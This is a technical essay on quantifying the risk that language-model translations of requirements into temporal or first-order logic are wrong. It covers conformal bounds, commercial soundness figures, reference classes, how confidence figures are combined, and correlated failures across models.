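Even a useless score can satisfy the joint-risk theorem. GPT-5.2 mistranslated about 48% of the sentences. A system that accepted 21% of its formulas at random would have a joint risk of 0.21 × 0.48, or 10%, yet about 48% of the formulas it accepted would still be wrong. With a perfect score, the system could accept 62% of the formulas, including all the correct ones and enough wrong ones to reach the 10% limit. The actual acceptance rate was 34.7%, closer to the 21% for random selection than to the 62% for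 perfect selection.

Someone who runs a service can use the joint risk to estimate how many bad formulas will get through in a month, but it is the wrong figure for deciding how much to lower confidence in a particular proof.

### What Amazon's 99% measures

The same distinction explains a prominent statistic about a commercial product. Amazon sells a service that checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. Language models translate the policy and the answer into logic, and a solver decides whether the policy implies the answer. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports "soundness" above 99%.

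In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues define soundness as 1 minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of *all* decisions, which is 1 minus the joint risk in the terms used above. They ran 563 questions and answers three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The service wrongly approved 10 (0.6%), so the soundness is 99.4%. This doesn't measure how often an approved answer is right, though readers could easily take the 99% figure that way.

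But a service that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. This one approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It also approved only 14.9% of the answers it should have approved.

An improvement can look quite different on the two measures. In the stricter setting, three models translate each answer, and the service approves the answer only if all three translations agree.

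| Setting | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three that must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |

Requiring agreement removed almost two thirds of the wrong approvals but also almost half of the right ones, so the remaining approvals were only slightly more trustworthy.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they publish the other figures beside it. They explain that their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. The measure is a sensible choice for those customers.

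The figure covers the whole chain, so it isn't a mistranslation rate either. A wrong approval may come from a badly translated policy or answer, and a mistranslation that happens to lead to the right verdict doesn't count as an error. The policies in this test were machine translations that nobody had corrected. In a small study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction reduced the wrong approvals from 2 out of 13 to 0 out of 20. That is encouraging, but a service that was wrong in one approval out of ten would still have a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 20.

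### Other ways to pick out a bad formula

Some plausible scores are uninformative. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, 2026) also translates each formula back into English, but it compares the two texts by their words instead of asking a model about their meaning. Its filter kept about 68% of 2,100 specifications, and about 94% of those were correct. Without the filter, 94.46% were correct, so rejecting about a third of the specifications did not improve accuracy. Word overlap is a poor guide to logic because "if a person enters, the arm stops" and "if the arm stops, a person enters" use the same words. "Correct" is also a weak standard here, since it means only that a solver gave the expected answer on whether the specification can be satisfied, and many formulas with the wrong meaning would pass.

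All the error rates so far count a formula that is too strong the same as one that is too weak, although normally only the second kind gives false assurance. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) concentrates on formulas that are too weak. A language model proposes several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them from strongest to weakest. The search starts from a strong candidate that another model judges sufficient for the requirement, and moves to a weaker one only if that model also approves the extra cases the weaker one allows.

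Their candidates are rules for cloud security, but the arm example shows how the search works. The search could start from `stop U reset`. Moving to `stop W reset` adds acceptable runs, in which nobody resets the arm and it stays stopped forever. Moving on to `F stop` would add runs in which the arm pauses for one step and starts again. The model should reject these, so the search ends at `stop W reset`, which is the right formula.

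Acar and Goldweber prove that the result is never too weak if the model never approves a bad step. If the model wrongly rejects a good step, the search ends early with a formula that is stronger than necessary. Users must still trust a language model, but it answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one (does this formula match this sentence?), and only wrongly approving a bad step is dangerous.

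In 20 cases that experts judged, this method never chose an unsafe formula. Taking the most common formula, the idea behind the self-consistency score, was unsafe in 25% of the cases. When the same model judged each candidate as a whole, without the ordering, it also chose an unsafe formula in 25% and rejected every candidate in another 30%. Twenty cases are too few to establish a low error rate. In a further 152 cases, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three formulas that were too weak, but they inspected only the ones that another model had flagged, so there may be more.

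### How many examples a small error rate needs

Wang and colleagues' rule cannot certify a budget below 1/(n + 1) from n examples, because the left side of the inequality is 1/(n + 1) even if the threshold accepts no wrong calibration translations.

| Calibration examples | Lowest joint risk that the rule can certify |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50% |
| 600 | 0.17% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% |

To certify the 10⁻⁴ that Rushby allowed for wrong formalization, the plant would need at least 9,999 examples with no accepted mistakes. The translator may make other mistakes, as long as the threshold rejects them. One accepted mistake would raise the requirement to 19,999 examples. If an expert takes ten minutes to write each correct formula, preparing 9,999 would take about ten months of full-time work.

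That is only for the joint risk. If the system accepts 34.7% of its inputs, a 10⁻⁴ risk among accepted formulas requires a joint risk of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which takes nearly 29,000 examples.

Tied scores can raise the floor much further. If the least doubtful group of translations contains L mistakes, the lowest certifiable risk is (L + 1)/(n + 1). With five samples, the self-consistency score can take only five values, so hundreds of translations tie at 0. In the STL calibration set of 600, that group contained 161 mistakes, so the floor was 162/601, or 27%. Adding the back-translation score broke up the ties and lowered the floor to 4.8%.

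Conformal methods don't need unusually large amounts of data. Even with an ordinary test, an engineer would need about 30,000 translations in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 10⁻⁴. Aviation engineers couldn't demonstrate very low failure rates by testing for the same reason. The requirement is easier to meet for a translator, because a model can easily produce 30,000 formulas, but somebody still has to know the right answer to each one.

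For a budget of 1%, by contrast, 99 examples could be enough, and several hundred would allow for a few mistakes. A plant's operators can therefore measure whether their translator is wrong in one accepted formula out of five or one out of fifty, which they badly need to know.

### How far a measured rate carries over

Published error rates vary widely, even for the same model. GPT-4o got 87.4% of Sundarsingh and colleagues' robot tasks right on its own. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports that it got 14.7% right in their tests, even with five worked examples in the prompt. Their sentences came from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices, and the formulas were often deeply nested. The prompts also differed, so the sentences don't explain the whole gap, but nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first.

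Quansah and Bonnah's system, trained on this kind of data, got 27.8% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models they compared it with, got 15.4%. These models are all old now, and current ones may do much better, but the finding about automatic checks may last longer. About 86% of the system's formulas passed checks that they were well formed, free of contradiction and not trivially true, yet roughly two thirds of those had the wrong meaning. In a sample of 100 such mistakes, 41 were errors of scope, such as `(p U q) -> r` instead of `p U (q -> r)`, and 28 came from confusing operators like "until" and "weak until".

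The measured error rate also depends on the benchmark's conventions. On the benchmark where GPT-5.2 got about 48% wrong, a much older and smaller model trained on that benchmark got only about 2% wrong. The smaller model probably did better because it had learned how the benchmark's makers write formulas, not because it understands English better. Their way of writing formulas is partly a matter of convention, since the benchmark pairs some sentences with conflicting reference formulas.

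Exchangeability is therefore a demanding assumption in practice. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated their system on delivery tasks and then tested it on instructions about sending messages, talking to people and exploring. With a target of 99%, it translated 84.5% correctly, so the failure rate rose from about 1% to more than 15%. The share of formulas for which it asked a person for help rose only from 4% to 6%, so an operator watching those requests would hardly have noticed the change.

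Wang and colleagues try to detect such changes with a filter in front of the translator. The filter converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its distance to the most similar sentences in a reference set. If a new sentence is further away than about 95% of familiar sentences are, the system sets it aside without translating it.

They tested the filter by calibrating on STL sentences of one difficulty and then switching to another, with a joint-risk budget of 10%. The filter reduced the joint risk from 12.3% to 7.6% when they switched from medium to hard sentences. It made no difference when they switched from hard to medium, where the risk stayed at 15.1%, because the medium sentences didn't look unusual. These results are hard to interpret because the joint risk in this experiment exceeded the budget even without a switch (12.5% for medium sentences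 and 13.7% for hard ones, compared with 9.7% and 9.4% in the main experiment).

Calibrating separately for each kind of requirement helps, but it leaves fewer examples in each group. Splitting 600 examples into three groups of 200 raises the floor from 0.17% to 0.50% for each group.

Some changes don't show in the wording. Sundarsingh and colleagues point out that whoever prepared the calibration examples may read an ambiguous instruction differently from the person who later uses the system. At the plant, "reset" might mean pressing a button beside the door when the engineers calibrate the translator, but mean sending a command from the control room a year later. "Stays stopped until reset" would still pass the filter, because the filter examines only the sentence.

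## The case that the probability cannot be estimated

Some critics accept that engineers can count some of the mistakes translators make, but deny that this count gives the probability that the arm's formula is wrong.

This view descends from James Fetzer's 1988 attack on formal verification. Fetzer argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract object such as an algorithm, but that a running program is a physical process. Only observation can show how a particular machine behaves, so no proof can guarantee it. Critics of machine translation see a gap between the formula and what people want, similar to the one Fetzer saw between the mathematics and the machine.

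Fetzer's argument rules out certainty but not probability. Engineers deal with physical things by gathering evidence and estimating risks, and Rushby replied in that way with his budget for the hazards of formal verification. The critics need further arguments to show that nobody can estimate the chance of a mistranslation. Some of these arguments rule out a single figure but still allow a range or an upper limit.

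### No answer key for intent

No algorithm can compare a specification with a user's intent, so every error count relies on a substitute for intent, and the substitutes contain mistakes too.

Lahiri checked specifications against tests. A specification should accept the right output in every test, and its completeness score is the share of deliberately altered outputs it rejects. Human reviewers had labelled the specification for shared elements "strong", but it scored only 0.6. People also write the tests, however, and at least three specifications failed because somebody had copied the expected answers wrongly, and one test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

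Reference formulas have the same weakness. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues used for two of their three logics contains 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas. A translator that always gives the same formula for the same sentence can't match both, however accurately it interprets the sentence.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, tested how well a reference formula represents intent. They had a panel of three language models judge whether each of 126 formulas captured the original text. Of these formulas, 70 differed in meaning from the reference even though a solver gave the same verdict on both. The panel reached a clear majority on 123, and on 38 of those it disagreed with the label based on the reference. In an earlier check, one cause of such disagreements was an incomplete reference. The translator had included a condition that the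 text supported but the reference lacked, so the comparison counted the better formula as an error.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the judge. The panel's majority agreed with the reference-based label on 86% of the formulas that matched the reference and 49% of those that didn't. Suppose these proportions hold for a translator that fails to match the reference on 10% of its sentences. Its error rate in the panel's judgment is then

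0.10 × 0.49 + 0.90 × 0.14 = 17.5%

In the earlier check, a single model was the judge and agreed on 97.4% and 55.2%. With those figures, the same 10% becomes 7.9%. Neither result is a real estimate, because the judges were language models and the panel's sample deliberately included many mismatches. But the two results show that a measured rate can be too low as well as too high.

The best reply is to include the answer key's own errors in the calculation. A formula that matches a correct reference is correct, so

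P(wrong) ≤ P(differs from the reference) + P(the reference is wrong)

The people who wrote the requirements can estimate the last term by reviewing a sample of the reference formulas. So although the raw count is an unreliable point estimate without an answer key, it is still possible to set an upper limit if those people can recognise a bad reference.

### Sentences with more than one right answer

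That reply assumes that each sentence has one right formula. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites human audits of translation datasets in which up to 48% of the sentences had several legitimate readings. The paper's system, also called FOL-Proof, accepts a formula that matches any of these readings.

The system uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence. Fixed rules convert each reading into first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". A solver then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to one of the resulting formulas. If the system finds no match after searching all the readings its rules can handle, it rejects the formula. If the search is incomplete, it abstains.

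FOL-Proof agreed with the reference formulas on 99.7% of 3,000 machine translations of deliberately difficult sentences. In all ten disagreements, it accepted a formula that the reference ruled out. Five involved sentences like "Some guard checks every door", which can mean that one guard checks them all or that each door has a guard who checks it. The other five involved sentences like "Some door is not locked", which FOL-Proof allowed to mean "No door is locked", a reading that the grammar permits but hardly any speaker would intend.

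A formula that matches no reading of the sentence is wrong, whatever the writer meant. If it matches one of several readings, it is wrong only if the writer meant another, and the writer may not have decided. The plant's engineers may never have considered whether "reset" means a button beside the door or a command from the control room. Until they choose, it is neither true nor false that a formula using the button matches their intent.

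When engineers haven't settled on one reading of an ambiguous sentence, a single error rate for translations of such sentences is meaningless, but a range still works. Suppose that out of 1,000 formulas, 20 match no reading of their sentence, 50 match a possible reading that the engineers haven't settled on, and the rest are right. The error rate is then between 2%, if all 50 turn out to be right, and 7%, if none do.

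Engineers can also make some ambiguities harmless. They could define `reset` as true only when someone presses the button and the control room sends the command in the same step. An arm that stays stopped until then satisfies the requirement under either meaning, though resetting it is clumsier. The method doesn't suit every ambiguity. To satisfy both "until" and "weak until", for example, the plant would have to guarantee that somebody eventually resets the arm.

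### Which sentences count as similar

Even if the engineers agreed on every right answer, they would still have to decide which error rate applies to the arm, because its sentence belongs to many classes with different rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

One plausible class is sentences that need three propositions in linear temporal logic, and GPT-5.2 got 50.3% of these wrong in Wang and colleagues' tests. Another is instructions for robots, and GPT-4o on its own got 12.6% of Sundarsingh and colleagues' robot tasks wrong. The arm's formula therefore has about a one in two chance of being wrong if we use the first class and one in eight if we use the second, and we can't tell from the sentence which class to use.

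The two figures also come from different models, and the older model has the lower error rate. Even with a single model, the engineers would still have to choose which error rate to use. If they add a time limit for braking, they need signal temporal logic, where GPT-5.2 got 43.4% of the three-proposition sentences wrong.

The usual advice to choose the narrowest class with enough data can be hard to follow. Wang and colleagues sorted sentences by the number of propositions in the reference formula, so strictly speaking an engineer needs the right formula to know which class a sentence is in. The engineer also can't assume that more propositions mean more errors. GPT-5.2 did worst on the formulas with the most propositions in signal temporal logic, but on those with the fewest in linear temporal logic.

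The narrowest class contains only translations of this sentence by this month's model. Its error rate could be close to 100% even if the model's average error rate across sentences is low, because models often make the same mistake every time they translate a given sentence.

The plant can sample its own formulas instead of using an error rate from elsewhere. Suppose the same model has translated 300 of the plant's requirements. Experts choose 60 at random, work out the right formulas, and find no mistakes in the model's versions. If 14 or more of the 300 formulas were wrong, a random sample of 60 would miss them all less than 5% of the time. The experts can therefore be 95% confident that at most 13 of the remaining 240 are wrong, or about 5%. They don't have to assume that a benchmark resembles the plant's requirements, because the random choice makes the sample representative. If the plant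 changes the model, they need a new sample.

This bound applies to the batch, and it is also reasonable for the arm's formula if the engineers know of nothing that sets its sentence apart. If they know that models often mistranslate "until", they should sample sentences containing "until" separately or have an expert check the arm's formula. The reference-class problem therefore rules out taking a point estimate or a bound from a benchmark, but it doesn't rule out a bound from a random sample of the plant's own formulas.

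### Conditions that nobody wrote down

An error count includes only the mistakes that somebody can recognise. Suppose the engineers assume that nobody will reset the arm while a second person is still in the cell. They leave this assumption out of the sentence, so the translator leaves it out of the formula and the expert leaves it out of the reference formula. The two formulas match, so the comparison counts the translation as correct. Testing another thousand sentences would make the measured error rate more precise but wouldn't reveal the omission.

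The formula is a mistranslation, because the missing condition was part of what the engineers meant. After an accident, though, it could be hard to tell whether they had taken the condition for granted or overlooked it.

There are at least two ways to try to estimate the number of unknown omissions, although a sceptic would conclude that nobody can. One is to use the rate of omissions found in earlier projects. If 12 of the 400 requirements in those projects later needed an extra condition, 3% is a rough forecast for new ones. It is probably too low, since some omissions in the old requirements may not have been found yet.

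The other way is to borrow a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Two groups of engineers separately list conditions that the requirement omits. Say the first group finds six, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's six. If it also found half of all the omitted conditions, there are ten in total. The groups have found eight between them, so about two remain. This assumes that one group's oversights are independent of the other's. People who work at the same plant tend to take the same things for granted, which makes the estimate too low.

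Both methods tend to underestimate the problem, so neither gives an upper limit, and on this point the sceptics' case is very strong. Translations can match the reference formulas perfectly however many conditions the written requirement leaves out, so no such comparison can bound the chance that one is missing. A useful bound on the resulting danger has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on the written requirement, such as months of operation behind extra guards.

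### Methods that give implausible answers

Critics can also object to the methods that combine separate judgments into an overall confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. For nine of the methods, they found a case with an implausible answer. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

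In their published example, Denney, Pai and Habli calculate confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. With equal weights, a flawless proof of a worthless specification would score halfway up the scale, although such a proof gives no reason to trust the computation.

Another method, by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, uses a Bayesian network. In their example, a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and a side claim states that the list of hazards is complete. Confidence that the engineers have eliminated both hazards is 90%. Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence in the side claim. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat those results and compare them with their own method, which multiplies the two confidences. The last column of the table shows the range that follows if nothing is known about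 a system with an incomplete list.

| Confidence that the list is complete | Bayesian network | Multiplication | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% | 89.9% to 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% | 76.5% to 91.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% | 0.009% to 99.999% |

In the network, confidence in the system's safety falls by less than four percentage points when the list goes from almost certainly complete to almost certainly incomplete. If the side claim were "the formula means what the engineers intended", an almost certain mistranslation would make just as little difference.

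A short calculation explains the odd result. Let s be confidence in the list and r the chance that the system is safe if the list is incomplete. Then

P(safe) = 0.9 × s + r × (1 − s)

The network's three answers all fit r = 0.864, which in effect means treating a system with an incomplete list of hazards as still 86.4% likely to be safe. Multiplication sets r to 0, the worst case. Letting r take any value from 0 to 1 gives the range, which is narrow when the engineers trust the list and appropriately covers almost all probabilities when they don't.

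Bloomfield and Rushby add that the last row would never arise in their own method, because assessors would already have rejected the argument as unsound. The middle case could still arise, since assessors might well accept 85% as sound.

Graydon and Holloway also criticise averages that depend on how someone divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an engineer splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of the evidence deserves less confidence than the whole. They are right about evidence from a single test campaign, but the method relies on assessors to notice the split and lower the figures.

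These counterexamples discredit particular point estimates, especially those that rest on a hidden assumption like r = 0.864, but they don't rule out bounds that assume no value for the unknown quantity. The lack of any track record is a more general problem. Graydon and Holloway found only two methods with evidence beyond worked examples. One had an experiment with 31 master's students, and the other had a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study compared the calculated confidence with how real systems turned out.

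### Translators that leave no reasons

Gordon and Matskevich raise a more basic objection in their 2023 paper. They argue that learned translators are incompatible with the purpose of a proof assistant, which is to produce evidence that others can check. A language model outputs a formula without a reliable record of why it produced that formula. The explanation techniques the paper discusses show which words influenced the output, but not how those words led to the formula. If the model mistranslates one word, nobody can precisely correct how it handles that word. New software and mathematics also introduce terms for which there may be little training data.

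They also complained that language models were bad at logic, which is much less true now. The objection about evidence applies however good the model is. An engineer can inspect how their grammar derived the arm's formula, but with a language model the engineer has only error rates for other formulas and again faces the reference-class problem of deciding which of those formulas are comparable.

The best reply is that one program can write a formula and another can justify it, just as a proof assistant's kernel checks proofs that other code found. FOL-Proof applies this idea to translation. When it accepts a formula, it produces a certificate recording the sentence, the grammatical analysis, the chosen reading, the conversion rules and the solver's result. Others can recheck all of this without knowing how the language model found the formula.

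So far, this works only for a limited range of English. On one benchmark, Clark and Katz report that the system accepted 77.8% of the correct reference formulas and abstained on the rest. When they required a certificate for every statement in a problem, the system answered only 25.5% of that benchmark's questions, all correctly. The system also doesn't cover temporal logic, so it couldn't certify the arm's formula. A language model helped write the conversion rules for each benchmark, although people can read and test them.

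Gordon and Matskevich make a good case against installing a model's formula without an independent check. Their objection doesn't rule out a point estimate or a bound, because people can measure how often a process fails without understanding it. For example, doctors knew how often some drugs worked long before anyone knew why.

### Deciding without a number

Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a subjective probability, a degree of belief that doesn't require a long series of similar cases. An engineer can be 95% sure that one formula is translated correctly, just as a voter can be 95% sure who will win one election. This answers the claim that a one-off event has no probability, but it doesn't make the figure accurate. One engineer could put the chance of a mistranslation at 1% and another at 20% without either being inconsistent. To bring their estimates closer together, they need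 evidence, such as the results of checking a random sample of the plant's formulas.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can do harm. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low. Words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

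People who refuse to estimate the probability still have to decide what to do. Suppose a second guard for the arm costs $20,000 and would prevent an accident whose total harm the plant values at $10 million. The guard is worth buying if the chance of that accident is above 20,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.2%. A manager who weighs costs this way and doesn't buy the guard is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if nobody at the plant has stated a probability.

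The manager only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, so a range may be enough. The guard isn't worth the money if the evidence supports a range of 0.01% to 0.1%, but it is if the range is 1% to 5%. If the range is 0.01% to 5%, the chance could be on either side of 0.2%, and the manager must either get more evidence or plan for the worst case.

For the arm, unstated conditions keep the upper end of the range high, and more test sentences won't lower it. The manager should therefore buy the guard first, because it protects people even if the formula is wrong.

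## How separate errors combine into one figure

Suppose the manager settles on a 1% chance that the arm's formula is wrong. The guarantee also depends on the system model, the proof checker and the hardware, each with its own chance of error, and the plant has other translated requirements. People combine such figures by multiplying the chances of success, adding the chances of error, or taking only the largest chance of error. For 40 requirements, each with a 1% chance of error, the combined figure ranges from 1% to 40% depending on the method.

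### Multiply, add or take the worst

Each thing that has to be right is a *link*, and e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ are the chances that the links are wrong. The guarantee holds if every link is right.

If the errors are independent, learning that one link is wrong tells us nothing about the others, and the chances of success multiply:

P(all right) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × ... × (1 − eₙ)

Adding the errors doesn't require independence. Imagine 1,000 similar guarantees, in which the formula is wrong in 10 and the system model is wrong in 20. At most 30 guarantees have a wrong link, and fewer than 30 if some have both errors. In general,

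P(at least one wrong) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + ... + eₙ

which mathematicians call the union bound. The total reaches the full sum only if no two errors ever occur together. That can happen. If one formula takes "reset" to mean the button and another takes it to mean the command from the control room, and the engineers meant one of the two throughout, then exactly one formula is wrong.

At least 20 of the same 1,000 guarantees have a wrong link, because the system model alone is wrong in 20. The total is exactly 20 if all 10 wrong formulas are among those 20. The largest single error rate therefore equals the combined rate only when all the smaller errors occur in guarantees that already have the most common error. Otherwise it is too low.

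For a few small errors, multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts give nearly the same result, so the seven elements in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* each need about 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall under either rule. Multiplying gives 0.993⁷, or 95.2%, and adding the doubts gives 1 − 7 × 0.007, or 95.1%. The rules diverge when the errors are large or numerous.

Kirsch's grading also gives a route the class of its weakest step. This is reasonable when the grades describe kinds of evidence, because a chain with one unchecked step hasn't been fully checked. The rule fails if somebody reads the grades as probabilities. Ten steps that are each 99% reliable would get a grade of 99%, but the chance that all ten are right could be as low as 90%.

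### Forty requirements

Suppose the plant's safety argument needs 40 translated formulas, each with a 1% chance of being wrong.

| How the errors are related | Chance that at least one formula is wrong | Out of 1,000 such plants |
|---|---|---|
| They all occur together | 1% | 10 plants have 40 wrong formulas each |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33% | 331 plants have at least one, usually only one |
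| No two occur together | 40% | 400 plants have one each |

Every row has the same average number of wrong formulas, 400 across the 1,000 plants, but they are distributed differently. A guarantee that depends on all 40 formulas being right warrants 99% confidence in the first case, 67% in the second and 60% in the third. Someone who knows nothing about how the errors are related can claim only 60% confidence. A technician who depends on only one formula faces a 1% chance of error in every case.

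Real errors are probably a mixture of shared and independent ones. A model that consistently mistranslates "until" will get several formulas wrong at once, while a misplaced bracket may affect only one. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a shared error makes all 40 formulas wrong, and that independent errors bring each formula's total chance of being wrong to 1%. The chance that at least one formula is wrong is then about 19%, compared with 33% if all errors were independent and 1% if every error affected all 40.

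To keep the total below 1% without assuming anything about how the errors depend on each other, the plant would need an error rate of 0.025% per formula, or one in 4,000. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, certifying even a joint risk that low takes at least 3,999 calibration examples.

### Why separate versions fail together

When errors tend to occur together, all 40 formulas are more likely to be right, but a backup or cross-check is less useful because it helps only when it is right and the original is wrong.

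In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. If the versions failed independently, two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million demands. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence with 27 programmers from two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, although the programmers had not communicated.

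Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how this could happen. Some inputs are harder than others, and hard inputs defeat everybody. For each input, let θ be the chance that a version from a given development process fails on it. For two versions A and B, the chance that both fail on a random input is

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where pA and pB are the average failure rates, and the covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both.

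When two translators find the same sentences hard, they are both wrong more often than their average error rates suggest, even if their mistakes on any particular sentence are independent. Suppose one sentence in 20 is hard, and each translator gets 20% of the hard sentences wrong and all of the easy ones right. Each then has an average error rate of 1%, and multiplying the two averages suggests that both are wrong on 0.01% of sentences. The actual figure is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2%, which is 20 times higher.

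Diversity can still help when failures are dependent. Littlewood and Rushby note that Knight and Leveson's own results show considerable benefits on average, and that Airbus flight control systems with diverse software had accumulated enormous experience with apparently no critical failure. But we can't calculate the benefit for a particular system by multiplying separate failure probabilities.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the original entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Where two programs in different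 languages both had failures, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires a test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is much larger than necessary for a long, thin triangle. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and different readings gave different results in borderline cases.

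Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of that 387, and voting is especially effective against a lone bad program. It can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

### How often language models share a mistake

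A cross-check between two translation models misses an error when both produce the same wrong formula. If they produce different wrong formulas, a solver can show that the formulas aren't equivalent, and a person will look at the sentence.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

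Later measurements also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that loss could come from weak models in the vote rather than from shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites an earlier range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

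Unrelated models could look alike because some wrong answers are common across all models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models in their set of 38 to estimate which wrong answers were common on each question. They also measured how different two models are by how poorly their answers to unrelated prompts compress together. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Choosing dissimilar models therefore removed about half of the shared failure beyond chance.

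Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 12 models and 224 programming problems to measure how much shared failures reduce the benefit of majority voting. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, that share of the gain was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and failures coincided even more on edge cases. Prompting one model in five different ways is therefore a poor substitute for using different models.

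Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. When both models are accurate, those may be mostly questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether programs failed the same tests, regardless of the wrong output. Many of the models in both studies are old.

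None of these studies covers translation into temporal logic, so any figure for the arm is a guess. Suppose two translators are each wrong on 1% of sentences. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 20% of the time, as in the example with hard sentences, and they then agree on the same wrong formula 60% of the time. The same wrong formula comes from both on

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12%

of sentences. The cross-check reduces undetected mistakes about eightfold. An engineer who assumed independence would expect a reduction of at least a hundredfold. The same caution applies when one model rates another's back-translations, as in Wang and colleagues' system.

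### One misreading in the formula, the code and the tests

Errors are most dependent on each other when one model writes the controller, the formula and the tests. If the model reads "stays stopped until reset" as "stops at some point", all three may contain the same mistake, and then the proof succeeds and every test passes. With a 1% chance of that misreading, the chance of a wrong controller that passes everything is also 1%, and more tests based on the same reading won't lower it.

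A model can also copy a mistake from code it has been shown. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* tested three models by giving them a requirement together with a faulty C program, without mentioning the fault. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 490 specifications with valid syntax, and 83 of them (17%) let the faulty program pass verification. For GPT-5.5, the stronger model, the figure was only 33 out of 727 (4.5%), but 27 of those 33 described what the faulty code did, and the other 6 were too weak.

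Among very simple programs, those without branches or loops, 43% of GPT-5.4-mini's valid specifications and 13% of GPT-5.5's let the fault pass. Faults in complicated programs rarely got through, partly because the verifier could hardly prove anything about those programs. The arm's controller is simple, so the figures for simple programs are the relevant ones.

Tests show the same effect. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that models had written and asked models to write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of it detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to detect. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026)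 counts individual tests rather than detected faults. When models saw the buggy code, only about 3% of their tests failed on it and passed on the corrected version.

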